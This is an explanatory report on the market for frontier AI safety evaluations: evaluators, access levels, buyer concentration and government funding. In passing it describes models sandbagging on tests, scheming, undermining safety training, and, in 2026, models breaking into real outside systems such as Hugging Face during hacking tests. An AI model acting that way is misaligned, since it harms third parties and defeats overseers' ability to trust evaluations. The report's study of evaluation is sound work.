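# Frontier AI companies and governments as the main buyers of safety evaluations

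## What safety evaluations are and who carries them out

A safety evaluation is a structured test for judging the risk from an AI model. It examines what the model can do, what it tends to do, or what someone can make it do. This report concerns tests of "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as those no more than a year behind the state of the art. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Outsiders need the developer's permission to test a model before its release, and the developer or a government often pays for the work. These few organisations can therefore influence what an evaluation costs, what it covers, how independent the evaluator is and whether a small evaluation firm survives.

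The standard example of a dangerous-capability test concerns biological weapons, and checks whether a model could coach an untrained person through laboratory work they could not otherwise do. Specialists identify the laboratory steps where novices get stuck, write questions about them, and put the questions to the model. If the model scores above a threshold the developer set beforehand, the developer's own rules call for safeguards before release. SecureBio, a nonprofit, built a test in this area, the Virology Capabilities Test. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, cautions in its report on third-party assessments that questions about pathogens may measure general microbiology knowledge and reveal little about the ability to make a weapon.

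Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a model or its safeguards fail. It overlaps with capability testing, but the two can give opposite results for the same model, because a model may have dangerous knowledge and strong safeguards, or weak safeguards and little dangerous knowledge. To learn what the model knows, a capability tester may ask for a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to answer any request. A red team attacking the safeguards wants the version that customers will get, and tries to trick it into answering requests it should refuse.

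Developers report the results in a system card, a document they publish with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. Most of what the public knows about outside testing comes from these cards and from the evaluators' own reports.

### Who runs the tests

Developers do most of the testing themselves. According to the Frontier Model Forum, staff usually check first whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and, if it has, whether the safeguards reduce the remaining risk enough to go ahead. Employees have the best access to the model and the most compute, but they work for the company that wants to release it, which is why Brundage and colleagues object to companies "grading their own homework".

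Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its safety evidence. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists three kinds of work that a developer may commission. Outside teams may test for a risk such as hacking with their own methods, or they may review the methods that OpenAI used. Individual experts may also try the model on tasks from their own field and fill in a survey. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, biologists took a helpful-only model through scenarios they had devised and scored how much it would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

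A review of methods is useful scrutiny, but the reviewers check someone else's experiment instead of running their own test. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI retrained it to be as dangerous as possible in order to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. It did not ask outsiders to repeat the experiment, saying that few organisations beyond the big AI companies have the infrastructure. Outside assessors instead spent several weeks examining the methods and results and recommending changes. OpenAI adopted some and gave its reasons for rejecting the others. The Frontier Model Forum describes another job, "supplementation", in which outsiders contribute expertise or labour to the developer's own testing programme, much as an ordinary contractor would.

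Government bodies also test models. They can use classified knowledge that private firms lack, but in Britain and the United States they have mostly relied on agreements with developers to get unreleased models.

Finally, anyone with an account can test a model through its public interface, without a contract or approval of their findings. According to Brundage and colleagues, most third-party assessment still relies on public products and information, which leaves large gaps. These outside testers usually start after release, and they cannot tell under what conditions the developer ran its own tests or whether it understated a bad result.

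Since 2026 companies and officials have also spoken of "auditors". Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI auditing" to mean that a third party, with deep access to non-public information, verifies a developer's safety and security claims and judges its systems and practices against standards. This is broader than testing a model, and an auditor might spend weeks on security practices and records of decisions but run few tests of the model itself. Several of the paper's authors work for evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have a stake in the idea.

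### What an evaluator can see

Evaluators sort their access into four kinds. The borders are loose, and one contract can combine several.

With **black-box** access, an evaluator sends inputs to a model and reads its outputs. This is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous or that a safeguard breaks. It is much weaker evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability or that a safeguard holds, because a failed attempt may instead mean that the tester prompted the model poorly or that the model is "sandbagging", deliberately underperforming because it has recognised a test.

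**Gray-box** access adds a partial view of the inner workings, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. Chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before its answer, fits here too when the developer hides it from ordinary users. OpenAI has given several evaluators direct access to it, and says that some cases of sandbagging or scheming may only be visible there. (Scheming is the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend.)

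**White-box** access means access to the model's full internals, including its weights, the numbers set during training. An evaluator can then examine what happens inside the model while it answers, or retrain it to find out what a thief could do with a stolen copy. This access is of limited use to a firm that cannot afford the computing. Anyone who downloads gpt-oss has it, but OpenAI ran the retraining experiment itself because other organizations lacked the infrastructure.

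**Outside-the-box** access covers information that is not in the model: training methods and data, logs of internal tests, records of decisions, and interviews with staff. It does not necessarily include white-box access, since an evaluator might read every document without having access to the weights. It answers questions about the company and the model's history. One example is whether the model ever tried to undermine its own safety training during that training, which testing the finished model cannot settle. Alexander Meinke, a researcher at Apollo Research, gave this example in an interview with the news site TechCrunch, relayed in Ukrainian by Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки*. Adam Gleave, who heads the research organisation FAR.AI, suggested comparing "checkpoints", copies of the model saved at intervals during training, to find when a worrying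 behaviour first appeared.

An embedded evaluator is a third-party evaluator who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. The main attraction of the arrangement is this fourth kind of access.

### The main evaluators

| Evaluator | Kind | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | How long a task a model can complete on its own; reviews of developers' risk reports |
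| SecureBio | Nonprofit | Whether models can help with dangerous biology |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | Tools for examining how models behave and why |
| Apollo Research | Specialist that began as a nonprofit | Scheming and deception |
| Irregular | For-profit specialist | Hacking ability and the security of AI systems |
| Gray Swan | For-profit specialist | Red-teaming of models and AI agents |
| Faculty | AI business of the consultancy Accenture | Red-teaming, alignment assessments and safeguard tests for Anthropic |
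| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | State institute | Tests of advanced models, and research on testing |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | State institute, in the US Commerce Department | Tests of advanced models, and work on standards |

An evaluator's legal form only partly indicates its incentives. OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors, and some decline on principle. A nonprofit with donors can more easily afford to refuse payment than a firm that lives on fees. A consultancy does not need the evaluation income to survive, but it may have other business with the same client. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. A state institute charges no fee and answers to ministers or officials, whose priorities can change. All these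 evaluators need permission to see a model that is not yet public.

### From pilots to pledges

Pre-release testing by outsiders began on a small scale, and no law required it. OpenAI says it began this practice with GPT-4, launched in March 2023, when it let outside teams try early versions. One was the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and that team later became METR.

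Later that year, President Biden's administration got AI companies to make voluntary commitments, including internal and external testing before release. Fifteen companies had joined by the end of 2023 and Apple followed in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). Britain and the United States set up their government institutes in the same period.

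The United States first imposed requirements on AI safety testing in October 2023, when an executive order by President Biden required developers to share their test results with the government (CGTN, 2026). The order did not require them to let anyone else do the testing. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In the EU, by contrast, the AI Act has since August 2025 required developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them.

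By 2025, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. For GPT-5, OpenAI organised outside assessments of areas including long autonomous tasks, scheming, laboratory planning and hacking. Participation was voluntary for both OpenAI and the evaluators.

Another executive order, in June 2026, brought in the American security agencies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that under the order, officials build a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and developers whose models meet the threshold may give the government access for up to 30 days before wider release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) stresses that participation is voluntary and that the order gives the government no power to approve or block a launch.

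In 2026 the tests themselves began to cause damage. In July, OpenAI's models autonomously broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, during safety testing, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. By September Anthropic had disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during hacking tests. Anthropic explained in an assessment that month that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The White House finalised its voluntary framework for hacking tests in early August, weeks after the first breaches, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). A month later the government had still not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains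 hidden* (2026).

These incidents weakened the case for waiting until just before release to test a model. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argued that a capable model with bad aims will do harm during training or internal testing. Meinke argued that outsiders depend on the companies to look for such behaviour and report it honestly, and he thought the incidents had shown that the companies would do neither by default.

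In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in an essay on every frontier company to give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and committed Anthropic to doing so at once. In the passage, which Gyges (2026) quotes and attacks in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the evaluators' tasks are to verify safety commitments, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a matching pledge on 12 September, as Mowshowitz (2026) records in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Both pledges were voluntary. Amodei's passage justifies embedding as a way to verify promises about the pace of development and does not mention the summer's breaches, though the timing and the arguments then in circulation make it reasonable to think that the breaches prompted both pledges.

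Anthropic was the first to act, naming Accenture on 18 September. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. METR's team followed in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, on terms that Mowshowitz considers weaker than Altman had promised.

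On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a pledge that *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies promised internal controls, an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to consider the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Taken literally, that auditor examines a company's controls and might never test a model. Anthropic's summary of the clause is looser, referring to "auditors or evaluators", so signatories may have some room to choose whether to buy an audit or an evaluation.

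The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that its enforcement was unclear at the time. In December, the six companies agreed to hire their external auditors by the 31st. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

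"Voluntary" may now understate the pressure on American developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a Senate bill that would require government approval before release as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". This suggests that a company would find it hard to refuse officials a look at a new model, whatever the terms of the June order. That bill and two House bills would make evaluation a legal duty, but Congress had passed none of them as of early December 2026.

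## How concentrated the demand for outside evaluations is

Anthropic, OpenAI and a few other companies are parties to nearly every known agreement to test an unreleased frontier model. Economists call this buyer concentration, meaning that a few buyers account for most of the demand in a market. A market with a single buyer is a monopsony, and one with a few buyers is an oligopsony.

Highly concentrated demand is a reason to look for buyer power, but it does not prove that the power exists. Buyer power is a buyer's ability to obtain better terms than it could if sellers had many other customers. It depends on what each side could do without a deal, and it shows up in prices, deadlines and contract clauses, whereas a list of purchases is enough to calculate concentration. Suppose that three developers buy all the tests for scheming, but only one firm knows how to run them. Demand is very concentrated,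 yet the firm may be able to set its own price because the developers are competing for its time.

### Drawing the market

Whether demand is concentrated depends on which customers belong in the same market. The usual test is whether sellers could take the same skills to other customers if their present buyers paid less. If they could, those customers count too.

A firm that red-teams chatbots has thousands of possible clients, since a bank, hospital, insurer or shop that has built an assistant on a commercial model can hire the firm to attack it. A firm that studies scheming in unreleased models, and needs to read their hidden chain of thought, can work only with the handful of companies that build such models.

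Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, treating frontier companies and the businesses that adopt AI as "two distinct markets" for independent verification organisations (IVOs). IVOs are private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems. The two markets are not fully separate, because testing an AI system in an adopting business's own setting may require information from the developer that the business rarely has. A hospital can choose who tests its triage assistant, but only the developer can answer an evaluator's questions about how the underlying model was trained.

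In the narrow market, only some of the companies that could buy evaluations do. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had lasting relationships with outside evaluators, while Google DeepMind used outsiders but seldom named them. Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent, and they knew of no outside testing of a Chinese model before its release. Interest has grown since. In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, which links to calls for embedded evaluators from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These calls are not contracts, but if all five companies followed through, evaluators would have noticeably more choice of client than at the start of the year.

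New laws will probably increase demand for outside evaluations more than the number of buyers, so demand could double and remain just as concentrated. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with it. According to Kalkar and colleagues, this requirement starts in 2028. It applies to much the same companies that already buy evaluations. California's SB 813 sets up a system for designating IVOs but does not require anyone to hire one. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to get independent external evaluations, but only if they can find qualified assessors. Brundage and colleagues listed Meta among the developers that had not signed.

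Only a model's developer can host an evaluation of it before release. An evaluator that Anthropic turns away may replace the income by working for OpenAI, but neither the evaluator nor the people hoping to read its findings would learn about the next Claude model that way.

### Paying, granting access and using the result

In AI evaluation, different parties often order a test, pay for it and use the results, although the word "buyer" suggests that one organisation does all three.

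| Arrangement | Who pays | Who grants access | Who uses the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer hires a red team before a launch | The developer | The developer | The developer and readers of the system card |
| A grant-funded nonprofit tests an unreleased model | Donors | The developer | The developer, officials and the public |
| A state institute tests an unreleased model | Taxpayers | The developer | Officials and the developer |
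| A bank hires a firm to attack its own chatbot | The bank | The bank | The bank and perhaps its regulator |
| An academic tests a released model | A university or donor | No special permission needed | Anyone who reads the paper |

A grant-funded nonprofit that takes no money from AI companies still depends on them, because it cannot test an unreleased model without the developer's agreement. It has no more developers to choose from than a commercial firm has, but a list of its funders would not show this dependence. If a donor leaves, the nonprofit can look for another, but if a developer withdraws access, the test ends regardless of how much funding the nonprofit has.

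Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, similarly distinguish authority over the design of an evaluation from authority over the resources it needs, including computing, data, funding and access to models. They treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, since the donor cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period. They treat credits from a technology provider as only partly under the evaluator's control. Applying this scheme to twelve African evaluation projects, they find that evaluators who controlled the design but not the resources were at most partly independent.

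The paper illustrates the difference with a 2025 international testing exercise, in which Kenya's AI safety institute wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. The published record credits the institute's staff as co-authors but does not show that Kenya ran the models. The paper's idea of resources is too broad for frontier testing, though, because it combines money and model access. For example, an evaluator can have a secure five-year grant but permission to use a model for only two weeks.

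The people who use the results are the largest and most varied group. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes regulators who learn of results through leaderboards, technical reports and audits, and investors and foundations who consider benchmark scores when they allocate money. Insurers and business customers also have reason to want good evaluations. Most of these users do not commission the tests they rely on. Kalkar and colleagues point out that outside evaluators usually come in because a developer invites them or commissions and pays them, and that the developer controls the terms in both cases. Public interest in a model's safety therefore creates few customers for an evaluator unless a government or donor acts on it.

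### Counting evaluations in system cards

The best published figures come from *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study that maps every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to its evaluator and funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% (about 353) were internal, which leaves roughly 166 with outside involvement. The study describes this outside layer as "thin". The same evaluators recur across developers, and developers sometimes fund the evaluators that help assess them.

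The same small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources repeatedly funds the evaluations, and the funding is significantly more concentrated than chance alone would produce. Researchers typically test this by assigning the funding links at random many times and checking how often the result is as concentrated as the real pattern. If that almost never happens, chance is a poor explanation. But a significant result does not show how concentrated the funding is, since with enough data even mild concentration would be significant.

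Funders are also different from buyers. A foundation that supports three evaluators adds to the concentration of funding even if it has never ordered a test. The study's finding is good evidence that evaluators share a few sources of money, which matters for their survival, but weaker evidence about how many customers they have.

The study covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, as it acknowledges. It may miss a lot, because some system cards, such as Google DeepMind's, don't name outside testers. A developer that publishes detailed cards will therefore look like a bigger customer than one that spends more but discloses less.

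Starting from system cards also limits the search to outsiders that developers chose to cite. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* searched more widely, but on a different subject that includes bias, privacy and labour. It examined 186 of the developers' own release reports and 248 third-party sources, and found the developers' reporting sparse and often superficial. Its figures are not comparable with the 519, but they show that a good deal of outside evaluation happens beyond system cards. Including evaluations that need no special access would make demand look far less concentrated.

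Counts are a poor guide to spending. Suppose a system card cites four outside evaluations, three of them expert surveys that cost $20,000 each and the fourth a long study inside the company that cost $940,000. The firm that did the long study has 25% of the evaluations and 94% of the money. The 68% figure has the same problem. Brundage and colleagues estimate that outside assessments receive a fraction of the effort of the most sophisticated internal teams, so the internal share of spending is probably higher than 68%, although no published figure confirms this.

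### A concentration index

With spending shares, one could calculate the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration. Each firm's percentage share is squared and the results are added:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring the market shares gives large firms extra weight. The index is close to zero in a market of many small firms and reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the thresholds from the 2023 merger guidelines, under which a market between 1,000 and 1,800 is moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson confirmed in February 2025 that the guidelines were still in effect, according to Reason's *Meet the New FTC—Same as the Old FTC*.

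The index usually measures concentration among sellers, but it also works for buyers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 10* allows the same or analogous tools to be used to analyze a merger of buyers as a merger of sellers.

Suppose that four developers account for all spending on tests that need non-public access, with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared shares, would be 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000, well above the threshold for a highly concentrated market. About 3.3 equal-sized buyers would produce the same index (10,000 / 3,000). If the two smallest buyers merged, the index would rise by 400 points to 3,400. A merger of sellers in a highly concentrated market is presumed likely to enhance market power if it raises the index by more than 100 points.

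These shares are invented, because the real ones are unpublished. Other invented shares give very different answers:

| Hypothetical market | Spending shares (%) | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Four unequal buyers | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 3,000 |
| Six equal buyers | 16.7 each | 1,667 |
| One dominant buyer | 70, 15, 10, 5 | 5,250 |
| The four unequal buyers plus 900 businesses | 4, 3, 2, 1, and 0.1 for each business | 39 |

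Six companies signed the White House accord. If they were the only buyers and spent equally, the market would fall just short of "highly concentrated". Equal spending seems unlikely, though. Anthropic's expected investment of at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation would come to at least $200 million a year over five years. Some of that may not go toward outside evaluators' fees, but it could still make Anthropic the dominant buyer.

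Adding the 900 businesses changes the index the most, lowering it from 3,000 to 39 even though the four developers spend the same amount. The wider market is the right one for a firm whose staff can easily move from testing frontier models to testing a bank's chatbot, but the 39 is irrelevant to a firm that can only do its work inside a developer.

Evaluators could make concentration easier to measure by publishing their accounts, and a few publish some information. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress and built the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark, lists clients in *Support us*. They include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the EU's AI Office, investment firms, and METR, which commissioned a software engineering benchmark. Much of this work is general research and consulting, not safety evaluation, but the list shows that an organisation with related skills can find customers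 outside the frontier companies. The list gives the client, the year and the kind of work, and may leave out jobs worth less than $30,000. Readers cannot use it to work out each client's share of Epoch AI's income.

### The sellers

Evaluators are scarce as well. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised nonprofits and government-backed institutes had "only a few hundred full-time employees" focused on the safety of frontier AI. They estimated that METR had about 21–50 staff and Apollo Research 15–20. The UK AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff, which would make it larger than METR and Apollo combined. A developer looking for a private evaluator could therefore draw on far fewer people than that total of a few hundred.

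Later announcements update only parts of this estimate. In November 2026, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* announced that six of its people would work inside OpenAI for four months. That would be 30–40% of Apollo's January headcount, though Apollo may have grown since. METR has agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that the two companies were expanding their outside testing at the same time, so they are drawing on some of the same small teams.

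This scarcity may offset the concentration of buyers. The evaluators specialise, so a developer that wants a respected opinion on scheming or dangerous biology may have only one or two places to go. Assessors already choose among possible jobs, according to Brundage and colleagues, partly by how risky the system is and how much they expect to learn. A firm with more offers than staff can turn down bad terms. Company auditing has a different structure, with many buyers and few sellers: in 2017, every company in the S&P 500 index used one of the four largest accounting firms, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). Frontier evaluation has few of both, and theory alone does not settle which side gets the better terms. (The effect on prices comes later.)

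The scarcity may not last. The same paper considers six kinds of organisation that could check whether developers follow their own safety rules, including accounting, consulting, security and law firms. Large accounting firms have strong reputations but may know little about frontier AI, whereas specialised evaluators have the technical knowledge but less experience of compliance work in other industries. Accenture's arrival shows that a big firm can enter quickly when a developer wants it to. In October, Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face, the model-hosting company.

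Other pressures limit who can enter the market. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the developer. That would be hard for a large consultancy like Accenture, which uses Anthropic's products heavily, and easier for a small specialist. But *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some specialists have come under attack for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with donated money and time. A client or government that takes either objection seriously has fewer evaluators to choose from.

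The main reason to doubt that scarcity protects evaluators is that a developer who dislikes an evaluator's price or conditions can often have its own staff do the test. The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessments can complement internal safety processes but "do not replace" them. An evaluator hired only to supplement internal testing competes directly with the client's employees. The evaluator has no equivalent alternative, because if talks fail, it can test the public version only after release, too late to affect the release decision.

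In-house testing is a poorer substitute for outside evaluation when a developer needs an independent opinion on its conclusions. Its employees cannot provide one, though they may be better at running a difficult experiment. Outside evaluators should therefore have the strongest bargaining position when they are hired to check a developer's conclusions, especially where a law or a public promise calls for a third party. Signatories of the White House accord, for example, cannot use their own staff as external auditors. They can still choose among auditors, and a general auditing firm may be enough for checking company controls.

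## Governments as buyers, funders and rivals of private evaluators

Public money is the obvious alternative to AI companies' money, but it does not always give private evaluators another customer. Besides buying evaluations by contract, a government can fund them by grant, run them with its own staff, or require companies to obtain them.

Suppose four developers are the only customers for a certain kind of test. A state that buys the same tests by contract becomes the fifth. It specifies the work, pays for it and usually decides who sees the result. A state that gives grants provides money but isn't a customer, because the evaluator proposes the project and the state doesn't order any tests. If the state tests models with its own staff, the number of customers stays at four, or falls to three if one developer decides the state's free test is enough and stops buying. A law that requires evaluations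 makes the four developers buy more, but it adds customers only if it covers companies that weren't already buying.

### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) buys evaluations, gives grants and tests models itself. AISI says it has £66 million in funding per financial year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing. In October 2026 the British government announced an additional £120 million for it, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

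Most of the visible activity is in-house testing. AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major frontier developers, according to the annual report of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026). AISI is also a customer, and its purchases are easier to trace than a developer's because British ministries publish their contract awards.

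| Supplier | Value | Work for AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities UK | £5,000,000 | Research and evaluations on hacking and autonomous abilities |
| Smarter Society | £2,300,000 | Running a fund to buy evaluations from outsiders |
| RAND Europe | £348,959 | Methods for monitoring AI risks to critical infrastructure |
| Faculty | £298,630 | Analysis of threats to models' safeguards |
| SaferAI | £63,543 | Review of AISI's own risk assessment methods |

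The largest contract drew 18 bids, 13 of them from small and medium-sized firms, according to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025). Quality counted for 70% of the marks and price for 20%. The final value was twice the initial estimate of £2.5 million. The number of bids suggests that evaluators are less scarce than developers' competition for a few well-known teams implies, although some bidders may not have been able to do the work well.

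DSIT's *Justification* (2025) records a single bid for the contract awarded to Paris-based SaferAI, and cites an "absence of competition for technical reasons". AISI therefore had, in its own judgement, only one possible supplier for this narrow piece of expert criticism, although it had a wide choice of suppliers for a broad programme of research.

Smarter Society's contract to administer AISI's fund for evaluations ran from October 2024 to March 2025. According to DSIT (2025), AISI wanted to "massively increase" its stock of evaluations, which the fund would pay for. The award notice does not separate Smarter Society's fee from the money for evaluators. Evaluators who sold to the fund may have dealt with Smarter Society, but AISI supplied the money, so the two count as a single customer.

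Faculty won its contract in November 2024, according to DSIT's *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024). It also tests safeguards for Anthropic, so a government and a developer have both paid the same firm for similar work. Stotles, a company that tracks public contracts, lists RAND Europe's award in *CNI Monitoring*. An earlier award of £293,151 paid for work on hacking evaluations and safeguards from February to April 2024, according to the government register Contracts Finder (2024).

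These six contracts total about £8.3 million, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget for a single year. Rethink Priorities accounts for 60% of the total. The list is probably incomplete, but it suggests that AISI spends far more on its own work than on outside evaluators.

AISI sometimes buys only part of an evaluation. For its chemistry and biology tests, it sought suppliers to write questions and grading rubrics and to provide experts whose answers would serve as a baseline, according to Stotles' *AISI ChemBio*. AISI was to give detailed guidance for each item. A firm can earn a living from such work, but it is more like a subcontractor than an independent evaluator, because AISI chooses the subject and draws the conclusions.

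Grants leave researchers more freedom. The UK government says AISI's Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 per project from a total of £5 million. AISI says it can mobilise more than £15 million in grants altogether.

Britain is also trying to expand the wider market for AI assurance, which means checking AI systems for those who rely on them. A £10.5 million contract for a Centre for AI Measurement, running from April 2026 to March 2030, includes helping industry develop and validate new assurance services, according to Find Tender's *Centre for AI Measurement*. That may help firms sell to banks and hospitals, but it does not fund tests of frontier models.

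### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISI, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026, is much smaller than its British counterpart. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, calls it "tiny" and puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British body's budget.

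Congress directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement but only "up to" $10 million of it on CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*. NIST could therefore give CAISI less than $10 million and still follow the instruction.

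Officials, companies and advocacy groups have backed more resources for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told a House hearing in January that the center could "benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026). The *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), which advocacy groups, universities and companies signed in April, urged Congress to increase funding for both NIST and CAISI. In June a House committee advanced a bill that would establish the center in law and authorise funding for it, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to increase the center's funding.

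FAR.AI, which sells evaluations to governments, was one of the letter's signatories. Evaluators may gain directly from a larger CAISI budget, because the center buys some of its tests. SecureBio (2026) describes a European contract as its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after an earlier award from CAISI. But CAISI cannot be a large customer on its present budget of $10 million. If it spent a fifth of that on outside evaluators, the whole field would share $2 million a year, about 1% of what Anthropic alone expects to invest annually in embedded evaluation.

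The center has relied on developers' cooperation for access to models. It also has a role in the Trump administration's framework for testing models before release, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

### The EU AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. According to its call for bids, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the office may evaluate a model to check compliance or investigate serious risks. The Commission may then ask the developer to reduce a risk or restrict the model's availability.

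The office has turned to contractors for much of the technical work. In May 2025 the Commission opened a €9 million tender in six lots, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). Five lots each cover a type of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; hacking; loss of control over AI; harmful manipulation; and "sociotechnical" risks, which arise from how people and institutions use AI. The sixth covers software and methods for testing AI agents. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, a post encouraging safety groups to bid, lists budgets of €1.8 million for CBRN, €2 million for hacking and €1.8 million for loss of control, leaving €3.4 million for the other three lots.

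Contractors on the risk lots run workshops with the office to identify how harm might occur and which thresholds should cause concern. They then build tests, fit existing public tests into the same framework, and brief the office regularly on new models and incidents. The office can also order red-teaming or an "uplift study", which measures how much a model helps people do something dangerous.

The new tests are to be private to the Commission. This makes sense because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass. Secrecy also means that a contractor probably cannot sell the same tests to anyone else, so the contract may not leave it with a product.

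FAR.AI leads the group that won the CBRN lot, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Its partners are SecureBio and SaferAI, and the subcontractors are GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. If the award matched the €1.8 million budget, the group would receive €600,000 a year for three years. That averages €100,000 a year for each of the six organisations, which might pay for one specialist at each. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot, and the consultancy Technopolis Group won the sociotechnical work, according to its *AI safety project work* (2026).

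METR also has a technical-assistance contract with the AI Office, on methods for assessing loss-of-control risks. The subject matches the €1.8 million lot, but METR does not give the contract's value. It describes the contract as "a small part" of its income, most of which comes from donations.

### Whether state money frees evaluators from the companies

State money should help an evaluator most when a developer offers bad terms. A firm whose only possible clients are three developers may have to accept a contract that lets the client delay the firm's report. A government contract that covers a year's payroll would let the same firm refuse. A government may also want work that no developer would commission, such as helping the AI Office monitor whether developers comply with the law. Public money, through AISI, already helps fund METR, which has chosen not to take money from AI companies.

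The sums are small. If all six lots of the European tender run for three years, it is worth €3 million a year, shared among at least eight organisations. That money could keep a small nonprofit running through a dispute with a developer, but it could not replace developers' spending across the whole field.

A government contract doesn't usually give an evaluator access to a model. METR relies on developers for what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models. AISI, itself a government body, attributes its "privileged access" to close collaboration with companies. The EU is a partial exception, because the AI Office's right to evaluate models does not depend on a developer's goodwill.

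Governments also accept help from the companies they test. The British package that gave AISI its extra £120 million included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab will look for biological threats and will not evaluate AI models, so the credits don't create a direct conflict of interest for AISI. But they give the British government a reason to stay on good terms with two of the companies whose models AISI tests.

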